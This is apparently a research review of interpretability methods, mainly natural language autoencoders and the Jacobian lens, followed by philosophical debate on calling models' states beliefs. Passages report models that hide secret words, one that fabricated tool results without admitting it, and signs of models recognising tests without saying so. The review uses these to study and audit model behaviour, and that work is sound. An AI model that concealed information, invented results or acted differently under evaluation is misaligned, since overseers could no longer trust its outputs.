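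The researchers themselves had trouble putting the concept behind the bishop puzzle into words. They describe it as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term or preventive goals, often by placing the pieces better. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it is unclear what the two puzzles have in common or what makes the concept distinct. They also linked it to familiar concepts, such as space and recapturing pieces, but these links give only a rough idea of where it belongs. The grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

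The players could explain individual moves. One wrote that the queen move stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn and prepares the sacrifice, which the player called "not natural". This explanation shows real understanding of one position in ordinary chess vocabulary. A player with a nameable concept should also be able to say which other positions it applies to.

To test this, researchers could give players a mixture of new positions and ask which ones belong to the concept they had studied. If players with the same training sorted the positions the same way, they would have something a word could refer to. If they found AlphaZero's moves but could not sort the positions, they would have gained a skill, like someone who can ride a bicycle but can't explain how she balances. Researchers could also test whether one player could use the new word to help another.

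The study was unlikely to produce a shared word anyway. Hewitt and colleagues point out in their position paper that chess players developed terms such as "fork" and "pin" through shared games and many rounds of discussion. But each of the four grandmasters in the study was given a different set of concepts, so no two had a concept in common to discuss.

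## Translating internal states into ordinary English

Coining and teaching new words is slow, so it would help to know how much of a network's internal state existing English can express. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training one language model to turn an activation into a few short passages of English, and another to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the passages must have carried most of the information in it. The passages could still be false, though, and much of the later work on the method is about this problem.

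### From numbers to English and back

The two models together form a natural language autoencoder. The first, the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the model being studied. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding, the numbers that would normally represent a word, with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five passages about the activation.

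The second model, the reconstructor, is also a copy, but it has only the layers up to and including the one the activation came from. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, without the original text, and a learned linear formula converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

The verbalizer has never processed an activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. Training begins with a warm start, which uses worked examples to teach the verbalizer what a description should look like. The researchers cut passages off at random points and recorded the activation at the last token of each. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read the same passages and list the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. But Opus never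 saw the activations, so its lists are guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that the lists introduce unknown biases.

The next stage doesn't use the lists. The verbalizer describes new activations, and the reconstructor turns each description back into numbers. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that lead to close reconstructions. Meanwhile, ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the original. If **h** is the activation and **ĥ** is the reconstruction, training pushes both models to reduce the average of

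‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

This formula does not require readable English, and some early runs without the warm start ended in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. A penalty makes this less likely. It grows as the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token move away from the ones it had after the warm start. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the fluent style comes from the warm start and the penalty, so it is not a sign that the descriptions are accurate.

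Fluent text could also hide a private code between the two models. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the reconstruction score measures

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, the usual score for sparse autoencoders. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The warm start alone typically scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. This is good evidence that a few passages of ordinary English can carry much of what distinguishes one activation from another.

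A score of 60 to 80% does not mean that English captures that share of what the model is doing. Each autoencoder covers a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. The researchers also scale all activations to the same length before comparing them, so the score ignores any information in the length. And because the score weighs each error by its size, a description could leave out a small part of an activation that might decide the answer, and the score would barely drop.

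A verbalizer could score fairly well without describing anything, just by copying the end of the passage. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) worked with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it scored 0.64. Their standard verbalizer copied little, and the longest run of tokens it shared with the text averaged 2.8. But the average was 11.2 for a version that received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens, and the reconstruction score alone would not have revealed the copying.

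### Editing the description to change the answer

A better test is to edit a description and see whether the model's output changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The verbalizer's description of Opus's internal state at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. Lindsey and colleagues had previously found that an earlier model, Claude Haiku 3.5, represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line.

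The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. The difference, **Δ**, is a direction that leads from the rabbit description to the mouse description. They then added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

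**h** → **h** + *α*‖**h**‖ **Δ**/‖**Δ**‖

The number *α* sets the strength of the change. At 0.5 or more, no line ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit redirected the line successfully about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the description picked out something that affects the rhyme. But adding a direction that the reconstructor associates with "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" regardless of what the original state was for. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave Opus a system prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalized instead of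 rewarded, and added the resulting difference to the activation at the end of the code. Odd answers increased more than they did with a random change.

This result is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edit did not introduce a word that the model could simply repeat. However, small details of the prompt determine whether Opus gives odd or even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect with the public version of the model.

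### Invented details

Descriptions often contain false claims about the text. One description of the couplet quoted an introductory sentence that was not in the prompt. Another, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. Most of the false claims were related to the text, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

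They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting related ones did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

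The researchers therefore advise people to read the descriptions for their themes and to check anything important by other means. This approach worked well when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer, and even before "vodka", the only word in the prompt that might have suggested it. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

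Other researchers are trying to reduce the errors. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes making descriptions more accurate and complete by training on preferences between them.

### The "Lone Star State" objection

Šekrst and Geld see a deeper problem than invented details. They argue that a sentence can identify a state without correctly describing what it does. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out of a line-up, but the description does not tell them what he did on the night of the crime.

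Suppose someone describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half, which identifies the state, and not the second, which characterizes it. If someone replaced the second half with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction, with no penalty for the claim being false.

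The main example is again the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One description of the model's internal state is "the state where Dallas is", and another is "the Lone Star State", a nickname for Texas. If the reconstructor recovers only what the two phrases have in common, which is Texas, both get the same score. A reader can see from the first phrase how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. Someone who had only the second, which is just as true of Texas, would know which state was active but not why.

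Šekrst and Geld admit that this is an idealisation, because a real activation contains more than Texas and the two phrases would not produce identical reconstructions. If the activation also recorded that Texas came up because of Dallas, the first phrase, which is the better explanation, might score higher. But the score is still limited, because what a state does depends on the layers after it, and the score does not involve those layers. If someone replaced all the later layers with random weights, the state would no longer help to produce "Austin", but every description of it would keep the same score.

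The editing experiments involve the later layers, because the researchers change the activation and let the model finish its answer. The descriptions of the rhyme and the reward have therefore passed the same kind of test as the Texas feature. Šekrst and Geld accept this but say the evidence comes from the change in the output, not the reconstruction score. They add that the number experiment doesn't establish what the state is. It could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and all three might respond to the edit in the same way.

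They also read the deletion results differently. If the score measured truth, a false claim should count as false whether or not it was related to the text. But related false claims helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score measured only closeness. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing with it.

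The objection seems right about the score and about any description that nobody has tested in another way. But the descriptions can still be useful, since even a false or incomplete one can suggest where to look, and the Russian case needed only a hint.

Šekrst and Geld reply that the advice to check by other means works best when people have little need for it. Researchers can search training data for mistranslated prompts, but they have no direct way to check whether a model represents that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in descriptions of Opus 4.6. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the output never mentioned being tested. They also found signs in 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting the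 test prompts to look more realistic tended to reduce the signs, as one would expect.

Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked artificial wording or a benchmark's format would have produced the same results. To narrow this down, researchers could, for example, collect real conversations in which students paste in exam questions. If the descriptions mention a test of the model just as often in those conversations, the state probably tracks the format.

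Šekrst and Geld propose a general check that takes less work and uses the autoencoder. A researcher would edit only the clause about what the state does and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score provides no support for the clause. If it changes, she can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the output changes as the clause predicts.

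### Telling a true description from a false one

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether descriptions that identify a state can also separate truth from falsehood. The experiment used the reconstructor of one released autoencoder to rank rival descriptions by how well they matched the real activation. The verbalizer's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival was a copy with one claim changed to something false, the original won only 60.2% of the time.

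Guessing would be right half the time, and with 35 cases the standard error is 6.7 points, so this result may be no better than chance. A person without help would probably do worse, because the judge could compare each description with the real activation and a reader can't. Rewording a description without changing its meaning made little difference, so a private code does not seem to be the reason. Denamganaï blames the training, which rewards a description for leading back to one activation and never compares it with a false alternative. Adding such alternatives to the training might help.

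The experiment treated the verbalizer's own descriptions as true, but these often contain invented details. If the original claim was already false, there was no reason to expect it to score better with the reconstructor. The true accuracy at detecting false claims may therefore be somewhat higher than 60%. However, the experiment tested only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it. It did not test claims about the model's processing, which worry Šekrst and Geld most.

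### When reconstructions improve and descriptions get worse

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions help with the kinds of question that an auditor of a model might ask. Some of these were about information that the model has but doesn't report well. Qwen3-8B guessed the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer, once from the text and once from descriptions of its own activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. So the descriptions brought out information that Qwen had computed but could not use well when asked directly. (Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the information was not hidden from a stronger reader.)

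The researchers also tested whether descriptions of Qwen's activations could help explain why it made a mistake. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the mark might have misled it, or it might have made the same mistake anyway. To find out, they removed the mark and asked again. They then gave a judge the description of Qwen's activation at the mark and measured how well the judge could tell the two cases apart.

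In a third test, Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool, and the researchers kept cases where it made up a result without admitting it. Descriptions of these passages sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied too much between training runs to be useful for comparing autoencoders.

They also used simpler tests, such as whether a description named a secret word that a model had learned to hide, or a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen answered without written working. All the scores they tracked rose during the first 100 rounds of training. The reconstructions went on improving until round 500, but the other scores went in different directions:

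| What the description should reveal | After the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hides | Mostly keeps improving |
| A concept that researchers added to the activation | Mostly keeps improving |
| Whether a misleading mark caused the mistake | Stays flat |
| The age of a blog's author | Stays flat |
| The historical period of a book | Gets worse |
| A plausible method for a maths problem | Gets worse |

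Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some of this information is in the activation but contributes little to the reconstruction. A description has limited space, so as training continues, details that improve the reconstruction may push out details that an auditor would rather have. Where scores stay flat, the activation may not contain much more to report. That would fit a separate study of several methods, including natural language autoencoders, in which activations gave no advantage in predicting the effects of prompt edits.

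These results partly support Šekrst and Geld. The score for naming a hidden word, which only requires identifying what is in the state, kept improving. The scores on the mark and the maths method, where the questions are about how the model reached its answer, didn't keep improving. But the score for a book's period fell too, and the period is a fact about the text, so the distinction between identifying and explaining doesn't account for all the results.

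The researchers improved most of the scores by giving the verbalizer activations from many layers and from earlier parts of the text. They also tried rewarding true claims. After the usual 500 rounds, they trained the verbalizer for another 50 with a second reward, based on Claude Opus 4.8 comparing each description with the text and possible continuations. This made the verbalizer's claims substantially more accurate but made it worse at naming concepts that researchers had added. Its other scores did not clearly fall.

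Using this reward from the start had a different effect, because a verbalizer that is penalized for every error can avoid the penalty by being vague. One passage was about an event where a Korean language programme gave out Cornell gift cards. The ordinary verbalizer invented links to the University of California, Berkeley, and to Loyola University Chicago. The verbalizer trained with the reward from the start described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is accurate but would also fit many other passages.

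The reward also can't resolve the objection about explaining. The judge was told to ignore any claim it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state, so the verbalizer gained nothing by making such claims more accurate.

Another problem is length, because the original method writes about 500 tokens for each activation. A full account of a 10,000-token conversation would take around five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This worked well for finding made-up results, where the signs were spread over the whole false passage, but badly for finding secret words, where the signs were strongest at a single token. People therefore need some idea of what they are looking for before they choose how much text to describe at once.

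### What comes through in a difference between two states

If English descriptions follow the structure of activations, they should also work when researchers add and subtract activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on four open models with a well-known kind of puzzle. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". If the arithmetic works, the description of the result should mention "queen".

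Across about 30,000 such combinations, 80 to 87% of the descriptions contained the right word, depending on the model, and almost none contained the subtracted word. A description of "woman" might mention "queen" even without the combination. But in cases where the third word's activation alone never produced the answer, the combination still did 77 to 82% of the time.

The researchers then compared models with versions that had learned to hide a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the altered models, sometimes even at tokens before the user's question. English seems to be very good for naming a specific difference between two states.

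Broader changes were harder to describe. Three other models had been trained on harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. Descriptions of the differences usually began with the genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject of the training only in passing. The judge treated these labels as the main finding and usually missed the harmful behaviour. The method averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the best alternative and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models.

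Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute the labels to the verbalizer's training. They also noticed that the descriptions seldom both revealed the secret word and gave many signs that the model was hiding something at the same token. The descriptions are short, so one idea may be crowding out the other. If so, an idea's absence from a description is weak evidence that the state doesn't contain it.

### Which states a model is disposed to put into words

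A verbalizer always writes something, even about information that has no good English description. Another approach is to ask which internal representations the model itself could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool for this, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

The lens measures how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at all later ones. The researchers average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

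J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂**h**<sub>final</sub> / ∂**h**<sub>ℓ</sub>

J<sub>ℓ</sub> is a table of numbers that converts an activation at layer ℓ into its typical effect on the final layer. The model's usual last step then turns that effect into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. J<sub>ℓ</sub> is an average over many prompts because, in any single prompt, an activation might affect the next word for reasons specific to that prompt.

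While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the lens ranked "halfway" and "done" highly, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The lens works best in the middle of the network. In roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly unreadable, and in the last few it mainly shows the next token.

The basic lens gives only single tokens, so a state that represents a black hole may appear as "black". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the lens to phrases. The method takes high-ranking tokens as possible first words and has the model complete each one. To get a direction for each completed phrase, it puts the phrase in a fixed prompt and records the activations over a neutral sentence that follows. It then ranks the phrases by how well their directions match the original state.

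One test used 2,400 sentences that each depended on a phrase the sentence did not contain. For example, a model has to identify "black hole" from a description of gravity strong enough to trap light before it can answer "event horizon". Across five models, the right phrase was in the top ten 36.6% of the time with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with a related lens. The figure was 21.7% for an older method, which needs a ready-made list of phrases. Replacing one phrase's direction with another's also moved the models' answers towards the ones that fit the new phrase.

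When the researchers themselves added the right phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten at least 80% of the time in every model. So the main difficulty was generating the right phrase, not recognising it. This is encouraging for concepts that English already has a phrase for, but other concepts would have no right phrase to generate.

Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the activations that can be formed by combining a few of the lens's token directions. Most features a model represents lie outside it. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, it could still recall simple facts. In the summary's example, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to find the capital, currency or continent. The researchers compare the J-space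 to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use.

These results suggest that words can describe an important part of what a model computes, even if that part is small. The lens shows what the model is disposed to write, but people can often describe processes that a system does not report, so something outside the J-space may still be describable. Nanda and colleagues explained how a network adds numbers on dials, although that network could not produce sentences. The lens could also make a concept seem easier to put into words than it is. A model might reason with a concept that matches no token or phrase, and the lens would show only the nearest words.

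The J-space also suggests a reason to distrust high reconstruction scores. Anthropic reports that the model's performance on reasoning tasks depends on J-space patterns, even though these are smaller in magnitude than other representations. Because the score weighs errors by size, a description could omit these patterns and still score well. That might help explain why Bazzani and Mossing's descriptions got worse at naming maths methods while the reconstructions improved, though they did not test this.

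## What happens when psychological words are borrowed for machines

People who describe a network in ordinary English soon use words such as "decides", "believes" and "wants", which they normally use about each other. These words are short and familiar, but a reader who hears that a model believes something may also assume many other things about it that nobody has checked. Computer scientists were already arguing about this in the 1970s, when people still wrote AI programs line by line.

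### Wishful mnemonics

Programmers name the parts of a program to remind themselves what each part is for. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers were fooling themselves with these names, which he called wishful mnemonics. If a researcher calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND, he has assumed what he was supposed to show. In a passage quoted in the post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott suggests calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher can still convince anyone that it implements part of understanding.

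Some programs of the time stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two items, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You* repeats McDermott's test for such programs, which is to rename the second item G1073. The program then records that happiness is a G1073, which looks much less impressive. But the program runs exactly as before, so the English name had added something only for the human reader.

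People name the features of a neural network only after training it, and the test works on those names too. If a researcher renames a feature labelled "deception" as F4471, the reader is left with a record of the passages where the feature is active and of what happened when somebody changed it. That evidence may be enough to justify the label, but renaming the feature lets the reader see how much of it there is.

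The test is harder to apply to words that whole fields have adopted. In psychology, attention means giving some signals priority so that they can guide behaviour, while in a transformer it is a calculation that gives tokens different weights and adds up the results. Psychologists have also borrowed from computing, and speak of the brain encoding, storing and retrieving information. Because the fields have exchanged words for decades, it isn't surprising that one vocabulary seems to suit both brains and networks, and this apparent fit is weak evidence that they work alike.

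### What follows from "believes"

If Anna believes that the bakery closes at six, we can infer other things about her. She will tell us it closes at six however we word the question. If she wants bread, she will leave in time to buy it. She will conclude that she can't buy any at seven, and she will change her mind if she sees a sign that says eight. We also expect her to hold the same belief tomorrow, and to tell everyone the same thing unless she is lying to somebody.

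Only some of these inferences hold for a language model. In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied GPT-J, an open model that is now old, and found a middle layer that was especially important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can adjust such a layer so that the model writes "Rome" instead. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the altered model also advises people to fly to Rome if they want to see the tower, much as someone with that belief would. But when it has to complete "Rome has a tower called", it does not produce "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could do both. (An edited fact may be more fragile than one learned in training, so this shows only that the inferences can come apart.)

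Changing one's mind also works differently for a chatbot. If a user tells it that the bakery now closes at eight, it will usually use the new time for the rest of the conversation. But its weights stay the same, so the next conversation starts from the old closing time unless the product saves notes between conversations.

The expectation that fails most clearly is that a belief stays the same whoever is listening. Suppose a user asks a model whether taking vitamin C every day prevents colds. If its instructions tell it to play a cautious doctor, it says that vitamin C doesn't prevent colds for most people. If they tell it to play a supplement salesman, it says yes. It isn't obvious what the model believes, or whether "believes" is the right word. People who disagree about psychological words describe this case differently, and some of their descriptions lead to different predictions.

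### Doing without the words

One response is to use psychological words less, or not at all. Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina argued in 2019 that researchers should apply rich psychological terms to AI with care. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, a 2026 commentary from the think tank Brookings, goes further and recommends that statutes use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", and keep "decide" for the acts of people and institutions. Similarly, an inspector can test a contract more easily if it states the image conditions and the acceptable error rate than if it requires a system to "see an apple".

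Someone who avoids psychological words can describe the vitamin case exactly. The first set of instructions makes "no" the more probable answer, and the second makes "yes" more probable. This description doesn't suggest that the model is lying or confused. The same kind of wording can also express a clear claim, such as that the model answers medical questions correctly 95% of the time under any persona. The salesman's answers would count against that claim.

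But we can't use the description to predict how the model will answer with a new persona, such as a pharmacist who owns shares in the supplement company. For that, we need a rule that covers more than the cases already tried. The obvious rule is that the model writes what such a person would say. To apply it, we have to think about what the pharmacist knows and wants, so we are using psychological words again, though now to describe the pharmacist.

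Finding substitutes for these words is also hard. In the comic dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), an audience objects when a speaker mentions a model's beliefs. The speaker tries "probability distribution", then "belief-like representation" and then "risk representations", and the audience raises a new objection to each. In *The new ghosts in the machine*, Brooker, Dutton and Mair think that the everyday words are mostly harmless. A programmer can ask why the software is "doing that now" without having any theory of its mind, but problems arise when philosophers treat such remarks as descriptions of what the software really is.

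Borrowed words can lose their old associations. James Watt measured steam engines against draught horses, but one horsepower is defined as exactly 550 foot-pounds per second, so people can use the unit without thinking about horses. "Believes" has no such definition, and until it gets one, readers will keep interpreting it by what they know about people.

### Keeping the words because they predict

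The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the use of psychological words because they help us predict behaviour. To guess a chess program's next move, we could in principle calculate every electrical change in the computer, or study the code. It is far quicker to assume that the program wants to win and knows the position, and then look for the best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. The observer works out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has those beliefs. In his view, they are real patterns in what it does, and there is no deeper fact about whether it truly believes anything.

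The vitamin case causes trouble for this method, because a rational system would not believe both that vitamin C prevents colds and that it doesn't. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) examines whether norms of coherence like this one apply to language models. An observer can keep the assumption of rationality by saying that the model believes the tablets don't work and wants to follow its instructions, which include playing a salesman. The observer can then predict that if the user says the game is over and her father really needs to know, the model will give the doctor's answer under either persona. If it keeps recommending the large bottle, the observer was wrong about its beliefs or its desires.

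Someone who explains a model's behaviour by its beliefs and desires can explain almost anything if they are free to add desires afterwards, such as a very strong desire to stay in character. This intentional stance is worth using only if we fix the beliefs and desires in advance and they then predict behaviour better than a simpler rule. Formal measures of goal-directedness are attempts to make that comparison exact.

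Dennett's method also looks only at behaviour. Chalmers notes that philosophers have gradually moved from such methods to ones that also use facts about what is inside a system. All of those facts are available for a network with open weights, but few are for a person.

### Applying the words to a character

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that as models get better at imitating human language, people become more likely to see them as more human-like than they are. Words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make this worse. He recommends that people keep reminding themselves how the systems work. A bare language model continues text, whereas we normally attribute beliefs to creatures that act in the world and can find out that they were wrong. Shanahan accepts that "believes" becomes more appropriate when a model is part of a larger system with tools, cameras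 or a robot body. Many current models can search the web and run programs, so his objection to the word applies to them less than it did to the models of 2022. Goldstein and Levinstein reject a related argument, that a system whose only input is text cannot understand prompts about the world.

In a 2023 paper on role play, Shanahan and two colleagues suggested a way to keep using psychological words without applying them to the model. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't believe that he has killed a king, but nobody could follow the play without saying that Macbeth does. Similarly, we can say that the salesman believes in vitamin C without saying that the model does. They also compare a chatbot to someone who plays twenty questions without having chosen an object. Each answer fits the earlier ones, but if the user regenerates the reply that reveals the object, the chatbot may name a different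 one. So at any point in a conversation, there is a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than one character fixed from the start.

On this account, the two answers about vitamin C conflict no more than lines spoken by two characters in a play, and the model itself need not hold any answer. The account also usefully predicts that the salesman will play down side effects, even if the instructions never mentioned them, and that the pharmacist with shares will be more tactful than the salesman.

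Shanahan's account would be harder to defend if the same behaviour kept appearing where it didn't suit the character, for example if a chatbot playing a salesman constantly warned customers to see a doctor. This probably happens to some extent, because companies train their chatbots to behave in certain ways whatever the user asks for. Shanahan could reply that training has given the model a default character, parts of which remain when it plays others. But the more consistent that character is, the less difference it makes whether we attribute its beliefs to a role or to the model.

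The comparison with fiction is also less comforting when a model can act. If a model playing a careless engineer deletes a customer's files, the files are really lost, whereas an actor in the same role only pulls out a prop cable. The character may have been careless, but the customer still needs to know whether the next character the model plays will do the same.

### Keeping the words in a weaker sense

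In *Propositional Interpretability*, Chalmers aims to explain a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot. A list of active features can't do this, because if features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition is not enough, because it leaves out the model's attitude. A model that represents a certain group as often being refused loans might be recording a fact or pursuing a goal, and it would act very differently in each case.

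He proposes building a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important judgements and goals. A log for the salesman might contain the goal of selling tablets, the judgement that they prevent colds, with probability 0.1, and the action of saying that they do. Another log might have the same goal and action but give the judgement a probability of 0.9. The customer would read the same words in both cases, but the first log describes something like a lie and the second something like an honest mistake.

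To try to find out which log is right, researchers could train a classifier on activations from ordinary conversations to tell true statements from false ones, then apply it to the salesman's sales talk. Chalmers describes a simpler experiment of this kind by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to play Othello. They then trained classifiers that could tell from the network's activations which colour of piece was on each square. When they changed the activations so that a black piece read as white, the network made moves that suited a white piece. This showed that the network used the information about the board in its activations to choose moves.

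Philosophical theories of what mental states are about use the same two kinds of evidence. According to Chalmers, some theories focus on information, meaning what a state correlates with, and others on use, meaning what the state causes. Philosophers widely believe that neither is enough alone. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like. The state should be accurate and coherent, it should work the same way across different subjects, and the model should use it. The vitamin case is a reason to check that it also works the same way across different characters. If the classifier marked the claim as false for both the doctor and the salesman, and altering that state changed what they said, there would be a good case that a single belief was behind both answers.

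Thought logging is still mostly a plan. A standard classifier covers only one proposition, and researchers have paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge. A log can also hide differences in method, such as the one between the "clock" and "pizza" networks.

Chalmers uses weaker versions of psychological words to avoid arguing about whether networks have minds. A thermostat set to 70 degrees plausibly represents the current temperature and has a goal, and he counts these states as generalised propositional attitudes. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he writes of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system quasi-believes something if people can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it is one. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware.

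If the doctor and the salesman appear in separate conversations, they are two quasi-agents with different quasi-beliefs. But if the user switches persona halfway through a conversation, there seems to be one quasi-agent on Chalmers's view and two characters on Shanahan's. One reason to count by conversation is that the salesman could use anything the user had told the doctor, such as her age, but the two would still disagree about vitamin C, which is a reason to count by character. Which count is better probably depends on whether we want to predict what the chatbot will remember or what it will recommend.

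Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that weaker words such as "quasi-desire" apply too easily. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. One could say that it quasi-desired to know more about them, but the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. Congdon thinks we will eventually have to decide which systems have real psychological states.

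That may not be necessary to describe a system. Saying that ELIZA has a quasi-desire to know more about its users lets us predict little else about it. ELIZA asks another question but makes almost no use of the answer, whereas a language model can use an answer many pages later. The prefix "quasi-", like the subscript in sentiment<sub>M</sub>, is therefore helpful only if people also say which of the usual inferences hold.

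### Meaning without a human measure

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think it is a mistake to start from a human concept and ask how far it applies to machines, as Dennett, Shanahan and Chalmers all do. In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, they ask what makes an AI system's output about anything, for example what makes a bank program's output mean that a particular customer is a bad risk. They begin with externalism, the view that what words mean depends partly on how those words are connected to the world outside the speaker's head. On Saul Kripke's theory, for example, a woman's name refers to her because someone gave it to her and other speakers passed it on, each intending to use it as the previous speaker did. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this intention may just be how humans happen to pass on reference. They want a more general relation, with the human case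 as one example.

A theory of this kind would probably imply that "vitamin C" refers to the same substance in both of the model's answers. The model learned the phrase from text written by people who had been in contact with vitamin C, and that history doesn't change with the persona. So the answers contradict each other, even if nobody believes either of them. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, similarly argues that a model's words can have meaning because they belong to a language that already exists.

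Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that these outputs have no literal meaning, because words have it only if someone produces them with the right kinds of intention, which language models cannot plausibly have. On this view, the doctor and the salesman don't contradict each other, because neither has said anything. That seems hard to reconcile with how people use the answers. A customer who buys the tablets has picked up a false belief from the salesman, and a pharmacist could correct it by pointing to the salesman's sentence.

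These theories of meaning matter when a word's use differs from its history, though none of them predicts what the model will say next. Under a theory based only on history, "lack" would keep its ordinary English meaning even in the prompts where the word made Gemma shorten its answers.

### What the wording does to readers

McDermott worried mostly about researchers who mislead themselves, but critics today often worry about the public. The Brookings commentary claims, for example, that human-like wording shifts responsibility from companies to machines. Recent experiments give this claim little support, at least for people who read a text once.

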